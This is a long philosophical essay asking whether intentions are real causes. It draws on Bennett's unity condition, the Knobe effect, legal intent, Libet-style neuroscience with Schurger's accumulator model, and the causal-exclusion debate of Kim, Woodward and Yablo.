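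Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour can sometimes show that there was never any intention. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The routine looks thoughtful. But if somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to inspect the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times.

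Skinner had students watch a pigeon learn to turn in a clockwise circle. When they described it as hoping for food, he gave them a simpler explanation, conditioning. Dennett argues that Skinner confused explaining the behaviour with explaining away the hope. In Dennett's view, such explanations discredit the flattering description because they are so simple, not merely because they are mechanical. If Skinner had given the students hundreds of pages on the pigeon's complex inner workings, they would have decided that it was clever after all.

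Skinner's own account also relies on something like a dormitive virtue. A man threatened by a robber for the first time hands over his wallet, though no one has ever rewarded him for doing so. Skinner has to suppose that some earlier experience resembled the robbery in the relevant respect, but he has no record of such an experience and can't say what the relevant respect is. He infers that there was one from the fact that the man handed over his wallet. An ordinary explanation is that the man wants to live and thinks the robber wants his money. Dennett adds that the evidence could have favoured Skinner. If people kept handing over their wallets after the robber had shown them that his gun was empty, we would have to class them with the wasp.

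This reply works against Skinner's account of people, but it doesn't undermine his experiments with pigeons or settle what intentions are. Dennett says we can predict a chess computer by asking what it wants and believes, without seriously holding that it wants or believes anything. In his later work on this method, the intentional stance, he has to say whether the same is true of people.

### Bennett on what intentions explain

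In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett begins with a thermostat to explain how a statement about what an animal wants can tell us more than a full list of its mechanisms. We could say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will keep the room there, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. The second description covers everything the first does and relies on a single mechanism, so Bennett rejects the first as false.

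An animal that hunts rabbits, by contrast, runs, digs, swims or keeps still, and goes by sight, smell or sound. These episodes share no single kind of stimulus or movement. They share only that each time the animal had evidence that something it could do would get it a rabbit, and did it. Describing the episodes one mechanism at a time would miss this. Bennett calls this the *unity condition*: a system has a genuine goal only if talk of the goal brings together behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. He treats the condition as a matter of degree, and doesn't think meeting it is enough for having a goal. On this account, the presence of many separate mechanisms behind a piece of behaviour counts in favour of explaining it by a goal, whereas defenders of the bundling argument treat a similar fact about the brain as a reason to doubt that intentions are real.

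Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett replied that if one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, we feel little temptation to say the creature wants anything. If many different clues lead to the same movement, the creature meets his condition.

Grouping things still does not explain them, as an example from Bennett shows. Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and by coincidence they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. We can say that Joe hates every city he knows with a ward system, but this explains none of his hatreds and gives us no reason to think he will hate the next such city he visits. The hunter's mechanisms may be like Joe's hatreds, and only happen to occur in the same body.

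To rule this out, Bennett requires that the animal have these mechanisms *because* they get it rabbits. Evolution can bring this about, since ancestors with rabbit-catching mechanisms survived to pass them on. So can learning, if the animal keeps only the methods that work. In either case, seeing it hunt in some ways gives us reason to predict that it will hunt in others we haven't seen. "It wants rabbits" therefore meets Bennett's test for an explanation, which is that it could have supported a prediction.

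The shopper meets both requirements easily. For the maze agent, the second is easier to meet, because its training kept the changes that led to the marked square. Whether it meets the first depends on what the training produced. In many mazes, a program that always followed the left-hand wall would reach the square and get round a blocked corridor on the way. If that one rule covers all the agent's moves, the agent is closer to the thermostat than to the hunter by Bennett's standard.

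Bennett does all this without saying whether wants and beliefs are causes, a "quicksand question" he is glad to avoid. His argument therefore answers the relabelling charge even for readers whom Davidson has not convinced. But anyone who wants to say that the shopper's intention made her legs move must go further and explain how a set of many mechanisms can act as one cause.

### Intention and blame

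"He did it intentionally" might also be a relabelling in another way, by expressing our disapproval of what he did. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment in which he gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead, and the harm follows. The other version is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment.

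Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. His aim and his indifference are the same in both stories. When Knobe asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, people gave him a lot of blame for the harm and hardly any praise for the help. Those who gave more of either were more likely to call the act intentional.

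The result is robust. Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018 in which laboratories in many countries repeated 28 psychological studies, found a somewhat larger difference than Knobe's experiment had. Its meaning is less certain. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people say "intentionally" because "not intentionally" would sound like an excuse. Edouard Machery argued that people regard the harm as something the chairman knowingly accepted in return for profit, and that morality has little to do with it. In one of his stories, a man who wants the largest smoothie in the shop learns that the price has gone up by a dollar, and says he doesn't care. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally, although paying it is not wrong. When the smoothie instead comes in a free commemorative cup, far fewer say he got the cup intentionally.

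Whichever explanation is right, the effect mainly concerns the word "intentionally". Hugh McCann found in 2005 that people were much more willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally than that harming it was his intention. Like the man who kept pumping the poisoned water, the chairman had no commitment to doing harm, and the dispute over whether intent causes behaviour is about such commitments. Knobe's result is a reason to distrust what people say about intent after something has gone wrong, including when a machine did it, but it is not evidence that people have no intentions.

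### How courts find intent

Courts decide questions of intent in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may *infer* intent, working out from the evidence what a person meant to do, or *impute* it, treating him as having intended something whether or not he did.

Criminal courts normally infer a defendant's state of mind from what he did and in what circumstances, because prosecutors seldom have direct evidence of it. As Gervais and Nay explain, the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks guilty states of mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. This scheme separates purpose from knowledge, which Knobe's question did not do, since the chairman knew that he would do harm but did not have harm as his purpose. Courts take it as a sign of purpose if a defendant met an obstacle and changed his method instead of blindly carrying on. The same sort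 of evidence keeps the explanation from being circular in the shopper's case.

Courts sometimes impute intent or knowledge to a defendant who may not have had it. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, if a man shoots at one person and hits another, a court can treat him as having intended to hit the second person. A person who deliberately avoids finding something out may count as having known it. Corporations have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes by assigning them an employee's state of mind, or by adding together what several employees knew. In civil injury cases, a person can count as having intended a harm he didn't want if he was substantially certain it would happen.

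Contract law goes furthest in judging intent by outward behaviour. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the defendant said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes also allow "electronic agents" to make contracts when no human reviews the deal. In these cases, the decision to use the program supplies the intent the contract needs.

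Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and not a property of minds. They are right about imputation. When a court holds a company to terms that its software negotiated, it decides who must keep the bargain, and it can do so without finding out how the software chose the terms. But their conclusion is too broad for the law as a whole. Transferred intent applies only if the defendant intended to harm someone, so it would not cover a gunman who hit a stranger after his gun went off by accident. A court that weighs whether a man fired on purpose is trying to establish a fact about him, and it can get that fact wrong.

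## The evidence that intention stands for many brain processes

A court that asks whether a man fired on purpose assumes that some fact about him when he pulled the trigger determines the answer. The obvious place to look for that fact is his brain. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have recorded brain activity before voluntary movements, but in different places and at different times. Some of them now doubt that "intention" names any one thing in the brain.

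Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, made a detailed case for this doubt. We can call their reasoning the *bundling argument*:

1. As people ordinarily think of it, an intention is a discrete state that stays the same from one context to another, comes before the action and causes it.
2. If the brain contains such states, the likeliest place for them is the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain.
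3. The processes that control action there are not discrete, depend on context throughout, and do not start with a single state that sets off the rest.
4. So "intention" imposes one category on many interacting processes, none of which has all the properties that an intention should have.

In the sense used in the first step, the shopper's intention to buy milk is independent of context if it is the same intention whether the cartons are blue or green, and the same one she had last Tuesday. It is discrete if there is a clear boundary between what it is about and what it isn't, it does one identifiable job, and it remains the same state while it interacts with others. On this view, the intention is also at the top of a hierarchy. It specifies only that she will buy milk, and lower-level states specify the route, the steps and finally the muscle contractions.

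The second step rests on what the prefrontal cortex seems to do. Its areas further forward deal with longer stretches of time and more complicated tasks. For instance, the frontmost part becomes active when people break off one task, do another and then return to the first. Some researchers describe patients with damage there as unable to form intentions and carry them out.

### Recordings from the prefrontal cortex

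The third step relies heavily on experiments by Joaquín Fuster and his colleagues, who in 2000 recorded from over 300 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had learned to match several tones with colours. They heard a tone, waited, and then had to press the matching colour on a touch screen. Some neurons responded only to the tone and some only to the colour, but many became more active in the interval between them, as if linking the two.

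The neurons' activity kept changing. Some fired during the tone and the wait but not afterwards, others fired at other stages, and even the linking neurons varied their firing with the time since the tone. Uithol and colleagues therefore object to the idea that the linking neurons held the intention "I will press red", because a discrete intention ought to produce steady firing until the monkey has acted.

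Human brain scans suggest that context matters even at the front of the brain. In an experiment from 2000, participants handled verbal and spatial information either separately or combined, and the areas further forward were more active when the two were combined. If the top of the hierarchy held abstract commands, it should be less sensitive to such details. Uithol and colleagues conclude that the forward areas track more complicated *relations* between details and so still depend on those details.

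There is good evidence that the brain activity changes, but this does not show that the intention changes. A football team can stick to its plan of defending a lead while all eleven players keep moving, and someone who watched only the left back would not see the plan. In the same way, a pattern of activity across many neurons can change while carrying the same information. Schurger and Uithol share most of the sceptics' conclusions, but in *Nowhere and Everywhere* (2015) they accept something close to this. They reason that the brain needs a different pattern of activity to produce the same movement from a different starting point, so the pattern corresponding to an intention must vary too, "even when, functionally speaking, the intention remains the same".

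An experiment that Uithol and colleagues mention in a footnote is closer to the shopper's case than Fuster's. Momennejad and Haynes (2012) had people work on one task while keeping track of the time, so they could switch to another after a delay. During the delay, the researchers could tell from activity in the middle of the frontmost cortex what the person was going to do, and from activity at its sides when. Just before the switch, the two areas exchanged roles. Uithol and colleagues rightly count this as evidence of complexity. But both pieces of information lasted through the delay, and they are all a person needs to remember to carry out a plan like the shopper's.

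### Many places and many times

Studies looking for intentions have reported them in many parts of the brain. When Lau and colleagues (2004) asked people to attend to their intention to move, activity rose in an area near the top of the brain, just in front of the regions that control movement. Carota and colleagues (2010) linked the intention to speak to Broca's area, which helps produce speech, and to parts of the parietal cortex, further back.

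In the best-known search, Haynes and colleagues (2007) let people in a scanner choose freely whether to add or subtract two numbers, a choice unrelated to movement, and showed them the numbers only after they had chosen. A computer program identified the choice correctly 71 per cent of the time from the pattern of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the brain's midline, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

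Uithol and colleagues do not dispute that figure, but they think it shows little. If an experimenter gives people two options and removes every other influence, the brain's response to the two will differ somewhere, and a program can learn the difference. That difference need not be a discrete state that causes the adding. To show that it is, experimenters would have to vary the context and find the same state having the same effect. This is a fair objection to inferring a cause from a correlation, but it leaves open whether the activity helped cause people to add.

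Studies also conflict on when an intention occurs. In a later study from the same group, Soon and colleagues (2008) predicted which hand people would use to press a button, with accuracy better than chance but far from perfect. Uithol and colleagues report that these predictions were possible up to 10 seconds before people reported deciding, while Schurger and Uithol put the figure at 8. If an intention directly causes an action, it is odd that it should come 10 seconds before one button press and a fraction of a second before another.

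These conflicts are evidence against a single organ of intention whose commands take the same form for speech, arithmetic and finger movements. They are weaker evidence against a more modest view that doesn't assume such an organ, because speaking and subtracting are different activities, and it would not be surprising if intending to do them depended on different parts of the brain.

Schurger and Uithol argue that the search for an intention in the brain would fail even with perfect data. They imagine a complete recording of the brain during many grasping movements, which researchers trace backwards from the muscles to look for the intention. To count as the intention, an event in the brain would have to cause the movement and occur every time we would attribute that same intention. But at least four areas of the cortex send signals directly to the neurons in the spinal cord that work the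 muscles, and those areas receive signals from many others, including each other, so tracing the causes back leads to more and more areas instead of a single event. They also cite a study of 37,780 fruit fly larvae, in which Vogelstein and colleagues (2014) used light to switch on selected neurons. Switching on the same neurons, even in the same larva, made some behaviours more likely but didn't always produce the same one.

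The problem is with the second condition. A driver can be right that a traffic jam made her late, even if yesterday's jam on the same road was made up of different vehicles. The evidence does rule out a fixed neural event that occurs whenever someone intends to grasp a cup, but recordings alone won't settle whether a varying set of processes can count as one cause.

### Libet's clock

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the most famous experiment on the timing of intentions. Participants watched a fast-moving clock and flexed a finger whenever they liked, without planning the moment. Afterwards they reported what the clock had shown when they first felt the urge or decision to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that German researchers had discovered in 1965.

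The build-up began half a second or more before the movement, but participants reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain had started the movement unconsciously at least 300 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to move. Many readers took this to mean that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything.

Libet's conclusion depends on the assumption that the start of the build-up marks a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered another explanation. Psychologists often model decisions as a running total of evidence that triggers action when it reaches a threshold. Libet's task provides no evidence about when to move, so Schurger and colleagues proposed that random fluctuations in the brain take the place of evidence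 in the same process.

Their model is a leaky accumulator, which mathematicians would recognise, as *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* points out, as a biased Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. In the standard form of such a model, the running total $x$ changes during each short time step $\Delta t$ by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

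Here $I$ is a constant push towards moving. The leak $k$ drains the total $x$ faster as $x$ grows. The noise $\xi$ is a new random number at each step, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and $c$ sets how strong the noise is. The person moves when $x$ first reaches the threshold.

In a made-up example, $I$ is 0.1, $k$ is 0.5, $c$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3, with time in seconds. Without noise, the total would climb towards $I/k$, which is 0.2, and stay there because the leak would cancel the push, so the person would never move. With noise, the total wanders around 0.2, typically by about 0.1 in either direction, and eventually reaches 0.3. Starting from zero, this takes about seven seconds on average. The same rule applies at every step, and no special event a second beforehand determines that the finger will move. But because the finger either moves or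 doesn't, anyone who saw only the finger would naturally suppose that a discrete decision had set it off.

The slow build-up then comes largely from the way researchers average their recordings. Suppose waves sometimes splash over a harbour wall, and somebody films the sea and averages the last few seconds before every splash. The average film will show the water rising towards the wall, because it leaves out every wave that rose and fell back. Researchers who study the readiness potential likewise line up their recordings by the moment of movement, so they average only the fluctuations that ended in movement. The average can therefore show a build-up even if the brain was not preparing to move.

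Schurger and colleagues tested the model by repeating Libet's experiment. They chose its settings to match how long participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in the averaged curve from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before movement.

In a second experiment, a click sometimes interrupted the participants, who then had to press the button as fast as they could. If the total is always fluctuating, people should react fastest when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative when reactions were in the fastest third than when they were in the slowest third. Nobody knew when the click would come, so the difference could hardly be preparation for it.

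### What the noise leaves for an intention to do

On this account, the build-up comes before the decision rather than resulting from it. Schurger and colleagues place the commitment to move about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they felt the urge. This timing removes Libet's main reason for thinking awareness comes too late. Schurger and colleagues leave open whether the conscious urge causes the movement.

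An intention can still affect behaviour when random noise helps determine the exact moment of a movement. In the made-up example, the constant push carries the total two thirds of the way to the threshold. If $I$ were zero, the average wait would be nearly three minutes instead of seven seconds. In the experiment, the push represents the demand to produce a movement at some point, and it has an effect because the participants have agreed to take part. *The performance of mind* makes the similar point that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move their fingers before the readiness potential began, and only their awareness of exactly when came late. They were like the shopper, who decides at two o'clock to go out at five. If noise in her brain makes her stand up at 5.01 and not 5.02, that is no reason to doubt that her decision got her out of the house.

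Work since then has mostly strengthened the case against Libet's reading. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, showed 15 people a slideshow of nature pictures. On some trials they pressed a button to move on when they felt like it, and on others the picture changed by itself after a similar wait. A program trained on scalp recordings to tell the two kinds of trial apart did little better than chance until about a tenth of a second before the press. When the researchers made the more usual comparison, between the moments just before a movement and an earlier stretch of the same trial, they seemed able to predict the movement much earlier. But simulated data that contained no signal gave the same result. The program's failure to find early information doesn't prove that there is none, though it did very well at the moment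 of movement.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, interrupted people with a probe and asked whether they had been aware of preparing to move. Contrary to earlier reports, the size of the early build-up before the probe was not related to their answers. Gavenas and colleagues think that people may gain access to the accumulating activity when a task prompts them to look for it, but that its onset is not the onset of a conscious intention.

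Schurger and Uithol conclude more broadly from the model that no single process in the brain initiates an action. They also suggest that the decision to move now may depend on signals returning from the muscles, though they admit this is speculative. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) does not support this suggestion, although stronger changes to the feedback might have had an effect.

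### Actions in competition

In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, proposes that options for action compete within the perceptual and motor systems themselves. Many philosophers of psychology hold instead that a reasoning system weighs the options in abstract terms, forms an intention and passes it to a motor system to carry out. On Burnston's account, when a person sees a jug of water and a bag of almonds, the sight of each activates a possible action, drinking or eating, together with its expected result. Thirst strengthens the first and hunger the second. The two suppress each other until one passes a threshold, and the person acts.

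Experiments support parts of this. People who learn that pulling a lever makes a light flash are later quicker to pull the lever when they see the flash. When monkeys face two possible targets and do not yet know which is correct, neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, signal both actions at once. In "go before you know" experiments, people have to start reaching before they learn which of several targets to touch, and they set off towards the targets' average position. Burnston argues that the brain must represent each reach in parallel to compute this average. The path alone doesn't prove this, because a single plan to head for the middle and correct later would also be sensible, but the recordings from monkeys make the parallel account more plausible.

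In this picture, a plan in words only biases the contest, by making some actions more likely to win. "Pet the dog" can't determine what the hand does, because dogs differ in size and temper and there are many ways to pet each one. Burnston compares the words to a grocery list, and gives the example of someone tempted by coffee who repeats "only tea after 5" to turn their attention towards the tea.

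He extends the account to longer plans through imagery. Someone deciding on breakfast pictures oatmeal or eggs, and the winning image sets off the matching sequence of movements, towards the pantry or the fridge. He also finds something like the commitment Bratman described. People become less sensitive to new information once their choice has crossed the threshold. But most of the evidence comes from choices that take seconds. None of it shows how a contest between possible actions could keep a plan to go shopping in place for three hours while the shopper reads on the sofa.

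Burnston's word "bias" also makes plans sound weaker than they may be. Suppose the shopper goes out on evenings when she writes "milk" on an envelope, and stays in on otherwise similar evenings when she doesn't. The note then determines whether she goes, even though other processes set the length of her stride.

Burnston recommends pluralism about intentions rather than concluding that they are unreal. On his view, anyone who explains an action by an intention should say which kind of cause they mean. He notes that if we define an intention as an abstract command that fixes what the motor system does, the evidence suggests there is no such state. If we define it as whatever our everyday explanations pick out, we find several kinds of state, including images, sentences that people say to themselves, and learned links between actions and results. Some explanations by intention may cite no cause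 at all. Pluralism is the conclusion that the evidence about mechanisms best supports. It implies that "she intended to" is a less complete explanation than it sounds, much as "the car has an electrical fault" is true and useful but doesn't tell a mechanic which part to repair.

### Pacherie's layers

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie had already divided intentions into levels, and Uithol and colleagues single out her work for making the traditional picture testable. In her account, a *distal* intention is a plan such as the shopper's at two o'clock. It is largely free of detail, and people use it to deliberate and to keep their plans rational. A *proximal* intention fits the plan to the situation at hand, such as by taking this street now. *Motor* intentions guide the movements, such as the grip on the carton. People are often unaware of their motor intentions. Fourneret and Jeannerod showed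 in 1998 that people correct their movements towards a goal without noticing.

Pacherie's account requires many processes, so finding them is no objection to it. Her critics attack the top level of the account and its link to the rest. The scans and Fuster's findings on neurons suggest that even the most forward areas of the brain do not work with context-free commands. Burnston adds what philosophers call the *interface problem*. The intention to grasp the ice cream doesn't specify whether it is in a cone or a bowl, or where the fingers should go, and it seems to be in a different format from the signals that control the hand. It is therefore unclear how the intention can select one particular grasp.

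The plan may settle only that the person takes the ice cream, while the sight of the cone supplies the grip, as it can in Burnston's own account. The top level in Pacherie's account would then influence the lower levels without fully determining what they do. Schurger and Uithol recommend a similar structure, in which higher processes can modify or override lower ones, but the lower ones can also produce behaviour on their own. The sides still disagree about whether the higher processes should be called "intention", and about whether every intentional action has to start with one. The example of a person grabbing a flying ball on impulse is a good reason to think that some intentional actions don't.

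### Was the brain the right place to look?

Kalis (2019), in *No Intentions in the Brain*, accepts the evidence of Uithol and colleagues but not the idea of intention they tested. Kalis argues that the idea of intention as a discrete inner cause is an academic invention, drawn from Davidson's causal theory of action and from the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a cognitive system. Ordinary people use the word more loosely. They say "I intend to go" partly to commit themselves and to tell others what to expect, and they hold one another to such statements.

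Kalis draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work to argue that having an intention is more like having a quick temper than having a car. It consists of a pattern in what a person does, says and feels. For example, Charles intends to go to a party next week. He prepares for it, avoids making other appointments for that evening, looks forward to it, and has an answer when someone asks whether he has bought a present. None of these is essential, but there have to be enough of them. The pattern stretches over days and includes Charles's surroundings as well as his brain, so it is unsurprising that scanners haven't found it. If he keeps saying that he will go but does nothing about it, there may be no fact of the matter about whether he intends to.

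This explains well why we judge intentions by a person's conduct over time. Two of Kalis's other claims are less convincing. Following the philosopher Richard Scheer, Kalis says that we do not describe intentions as lasting from one time to another, as we would if they were states. But it is not odd to say that from two o'clock until the shopper's flatmate came home with milk at half past four, the shopper intended to go out. Kalis also says that nobody can have an intention for only a very short time. But if the flatmate had walked in ten seconds after the shopper decided to go, it would still be natural to say that the shopper had intended to go.

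The more serious difficulty is that, for Kalis, intentions cause nothing. Kalis says the pattern is evidence that Charles has an intention but isn't the intention itself. On this view, Charles himself causes his actions, in a sense that does not reduce to states inside him causing them. Kalis admits that this kind of causation is just as contested as the kind it replaces. It also leaves unexplained why Charles's preparations, his refusals of other invitations and his arrival at the party are coordinated. A lasting state of Charles would explain this, even if that state consisted of many processes and looked different from day to day.

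In their version of the idea that intentions are not in the brain, Schurger and Uithol suggest that we read intentions into behaviour when we observe it. They cite Knobe's work on how people judge harm and help, but that work is evidence about the people judging. Observers' judgements could differ even if the person they observe has a real intention, just as two witnesses can disagree about the speed of a car.

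### From many processes to none

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland went much further in 1981, arguing that folk psychology is a theory and that it is false. According to Burnston's summary, Churchland took the theory to be that our heads contain sentence-like states, which combine like the steps of a logical argument. For example, "I want milk" and "the shop has milk" would lead to "I will go to the shop". Churchland thought the brain works quite differently. He also complained that folk psychology had hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks and explained nothing about sleep or mental illness. His position, *eliminative materialism*, is that beliefs, desires and intentions do not exist, and that mature neuroscience will replace them as chemistry replaced phlogiston.

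Critics objected that Churchland refutes himself, since he seems to believe that there are no beliefs. He answered that the objection assumes what is in dispute. By the same reasoning, someone who thought that life required a vital spirit could say that anyone who denied the spirit must be dead.

A better objection is that the evidence doesn't establish his conclusion. The recordings count against a discrete, unchanging command in the prefrontal cortex, but they count against intentions only if an intention has to be such a command. Bratman's account doesn't require that, because it defines intentions by what they do. Uithol and colleagues don't ask people to give up the concept in everyday life, but they urge neuroscientists to stop looking for intentions and to study how "structures that are stable enough to control complex actions" emerge from interacting processes. A follower of Bratman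 could take those structures to be intentions.

Folk psychology also has a record of success that phlogiston theory lacked by the time chemists gave it up. Oxygen explained what phlogiston had explained, and more. The shopper's sister can predict from a single phone call, three hours ahead, that the shopper will be in the corner shop shortly after five, and no neural theory yet lets anyone predict this.

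## How a state made of many processes can still be a cause

The sister's accurate prediction does not show that the intention caused the walk. Suppose a neuroscientist could list every neuron that fired in the shopper's head at five o'clock, and that this firing was enough to move her legs. The list would not include the intention as a separate item, so we would still need to explain how the intention could also be a cause.

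Philosophers call this the *exclusion problem*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, much of the recent work on it follows a 1968 paper by Norman Malcolm, as Jaegwon Kim refined it from 1989 onwards. Applied to the shopper, the argument runs:

1. Some physical state of her brain was enough to make her legs move.
2. Her intention is not identical with that state, because a different pattern of firing could also have been an intention to go to the shop.
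3. Except by coincidence, as when two gunmen hit the same man at the same moment, an event does not have two causes that would each have been enough.
4. So the physical state made her legs move, and the intention did nothing.

The physical state is the *realiser* of her intention, meaning the arrangement that makes it true, on this occasion, that she intends to go. Davidson's claim that reasons are causes does not answer the argument, because Kim could agree that the event in her head caused the walk and still hold that it did so because of its physical properties, not because it was an intention.

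Some philosophers reject the second step and say that the intention is the firing. This is plausible for a single moment but harder to maintain for a whole afternoon, because the firing changes while the plan stays the same. Others doubt the third step, because an intention and its realiser are not independent in the way the two gunmen are. In the encyclopedia's example, Gus treads on Lilian's toe. Both Gus and his foot hurt her, and nobody concludes that only one of them caused the pain.

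If the argument works, then storms, hearts and traffic jams cause nothing either, because they have realisers just as intentions do. Many philosophers take this as a sign that something is wrong with the argument. Kim's sympathisers reply, fairly, that we still need to explain how such things can be causes.

### What to hold fixed

James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, starts from an account of causation based on *interventions*, changes made to one variable from outside to see what else changes. On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would be followed by a regular change in Y. A barometer doesn't cause storms, because turning its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. But if the shopper's flatmate changes her intention by talking her out of going at half past four, she stays in.

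A defender of Kim will want a stricter test, in which we remove whatever makes her brain state an intention, keep every physical detail the same, and see whether she still goes. It seems she would, since her neurons would still be firing. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed.

Suppose a shop's card machine requires a PIN whenever the bill is more than £100. Nobody can change the total while keeping every item and price the same, because the total is the sum of the prices. This is a fact about arithmetic, and it does not show whether the total affects the machine. The way to find out is to add or remove items and watch what the machine does. Similarly, the only way to change an intention is to change something in the brain, so asking what would happen if the intention changed and the brain did not is asking about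 an impossible case.

Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's own theory requires a tester to hold other causes fixed, including the neurons, so it supports Kim after all. Woodward replied that the requirement applies only to variables that can be set independently of each other. This looks like a repair to the theory, but a reasonable one, since without it no total or average would count as a cause.

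Kim also wanted the mind to *produce* the movement, as a push produces motion, and thought that merely making a difference to it was not enough. Philosophers still disagree about whether causation requires production. But someone who wants to get the shopper to stay at home needs to know what makes a difference to her going, and an account of what produces her movements would help only if it supplied that.

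### Yablo's pigeon

In a 1992 paper, Stephen Yablo gave another reason for preferring the intention to the neurons as the cause. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson card too, so the better answer to "What made it peck?" is that the card was red. Yablo's principle, which he called *proportionality*, is that a cause should include what the effect depended on and leave out what made no difference to it.

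The shopper's intention is like red, and the exact pattern of firing in her brain is like scarlet. She would still have gone if a few neurons had fired a millisecond later. Her intention covers the patterns that would have sent her out and excludes the others.

Christian List and Peter Menzies go further than Yablo and argue that the higher-level state often excludes its realiser as the cause, reversing Kim's argument. Woodward thinks both can be causes, and the pigeon example supports him. Replacing the scarlet card with a green one stops the pecking, so it is true that the card's being scarlet made a difference. That claim just leaves out what would have happened with a crimson card.

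McDonnell (2016) argues that attempts to rescue mental causes from exclusion should not rely on proportionality. Laura Franklin-Hall pointed out that whether a cause counts as proportional depends on which alternatives one compares. If the only possible cards are scarlet and cyan, then "scarlet" fits the pecking perfectly. Woodward answers that an explanation restricted to those two colours does not cover the other reds or green. That is a good reason to prefer "red" as an explanation, but it does not by itself show that redness has causal powers of its own. The pigeon example is persuasive because it is set up so that every shade of red gets the same peck. We would have to find out whether intentions are like that.

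### When it matters how the state comes about

Woodward holds that a higher-level state causes an effect only if all, or almost all, of the lower-level states that can realise it have that effect or give it the same probability. For example, very many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and they all have nearly the same effect on its pressure. Once we know the temperature, further detail about the molecules doesn't improve our prediction of the pressure.

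Some invented numbers show the difference this makes. Suppose people who plan to go out for milk at five hold that plan in one of two ways. Some picture themselves taking their coat when the kitchen clock reaches five, and others repeat the words "I must get milk". The table gives the chance that they go in each of two imaginary towns.

| | Plan held as a picture | Plan held as words | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
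| Northtown | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Southtown | 95% | 30% | 10% |

In Northtown, giving somebody the intention raises the chance of their going by 80 percentage points, whichever way they hold it. The intention is a well-behaved cause. In Southtown, it raises the chance by 85 points or by 20, depending on how the change comes about. If a share $w$ of the people given the intention hold it as a picture, the chance that one of them goes is

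$$P(\text{goes}) = 0.95w + 0.30(1 - w)$$

If twelve people in thirteen normally hold their plans as pictures, this comes to exactly 0.90. A researcher who only counted how many people with the intention went out would therefore find the same figure in both towns. The difference would appear only when somebody tried to change people's intentions. If a poster got everyone in Southtown to repeat the words, 30 per cent of them would go out, which the researcher could not have predicted from the 90 per cent figure.

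Spirtes and Scheines (2004) describe the same problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using a hypothetical example in which one kind of cholesterol (LDL) causes heart disease and another (HDL) prevents it. A person with medium total cholesterol has an 80 per cent chance of heart disease if they have much LDL and little HDL, but a 10 per cent chance if they have the reverse. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore an *ambiguous manipulation*, because its effect depends on the mix of LDL and HDL, which the instruction doesn't specify. The other figures in the example imply that about 61 per cent of people who already have a medium total get heart disease, which doesn't match the risk for either mix.

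A randomised trial might not reveal this problem. If its diet lowered LDL, the result would be clear and repeatable, but researchers couldn't tell from the data that another diet producing the same total cholesterol could do harm. Spirtes and Scheines think such ambiguity may explain why some experiments fail to replicate, and they mention psychology in particular.

They then change the numbers so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30 per cent risk. Total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease, although it is still a mixture of two things. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. A grouping can therefore have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another. Similarly, the shopper's intention might determine whether she goes out but not how fast she walks.

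*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) turns this into a recipe for constructing higher-level causes. Write $\text{man}(i)$ for setting a system's fine details to the state $i$. Two states $i_1$ and $i_2$ belong in the same *causal class* if, for every possible outcome $j$,

$$P(j \mid \text{man}(i_1)) = P(j \mid \text{man}(i_2))$$

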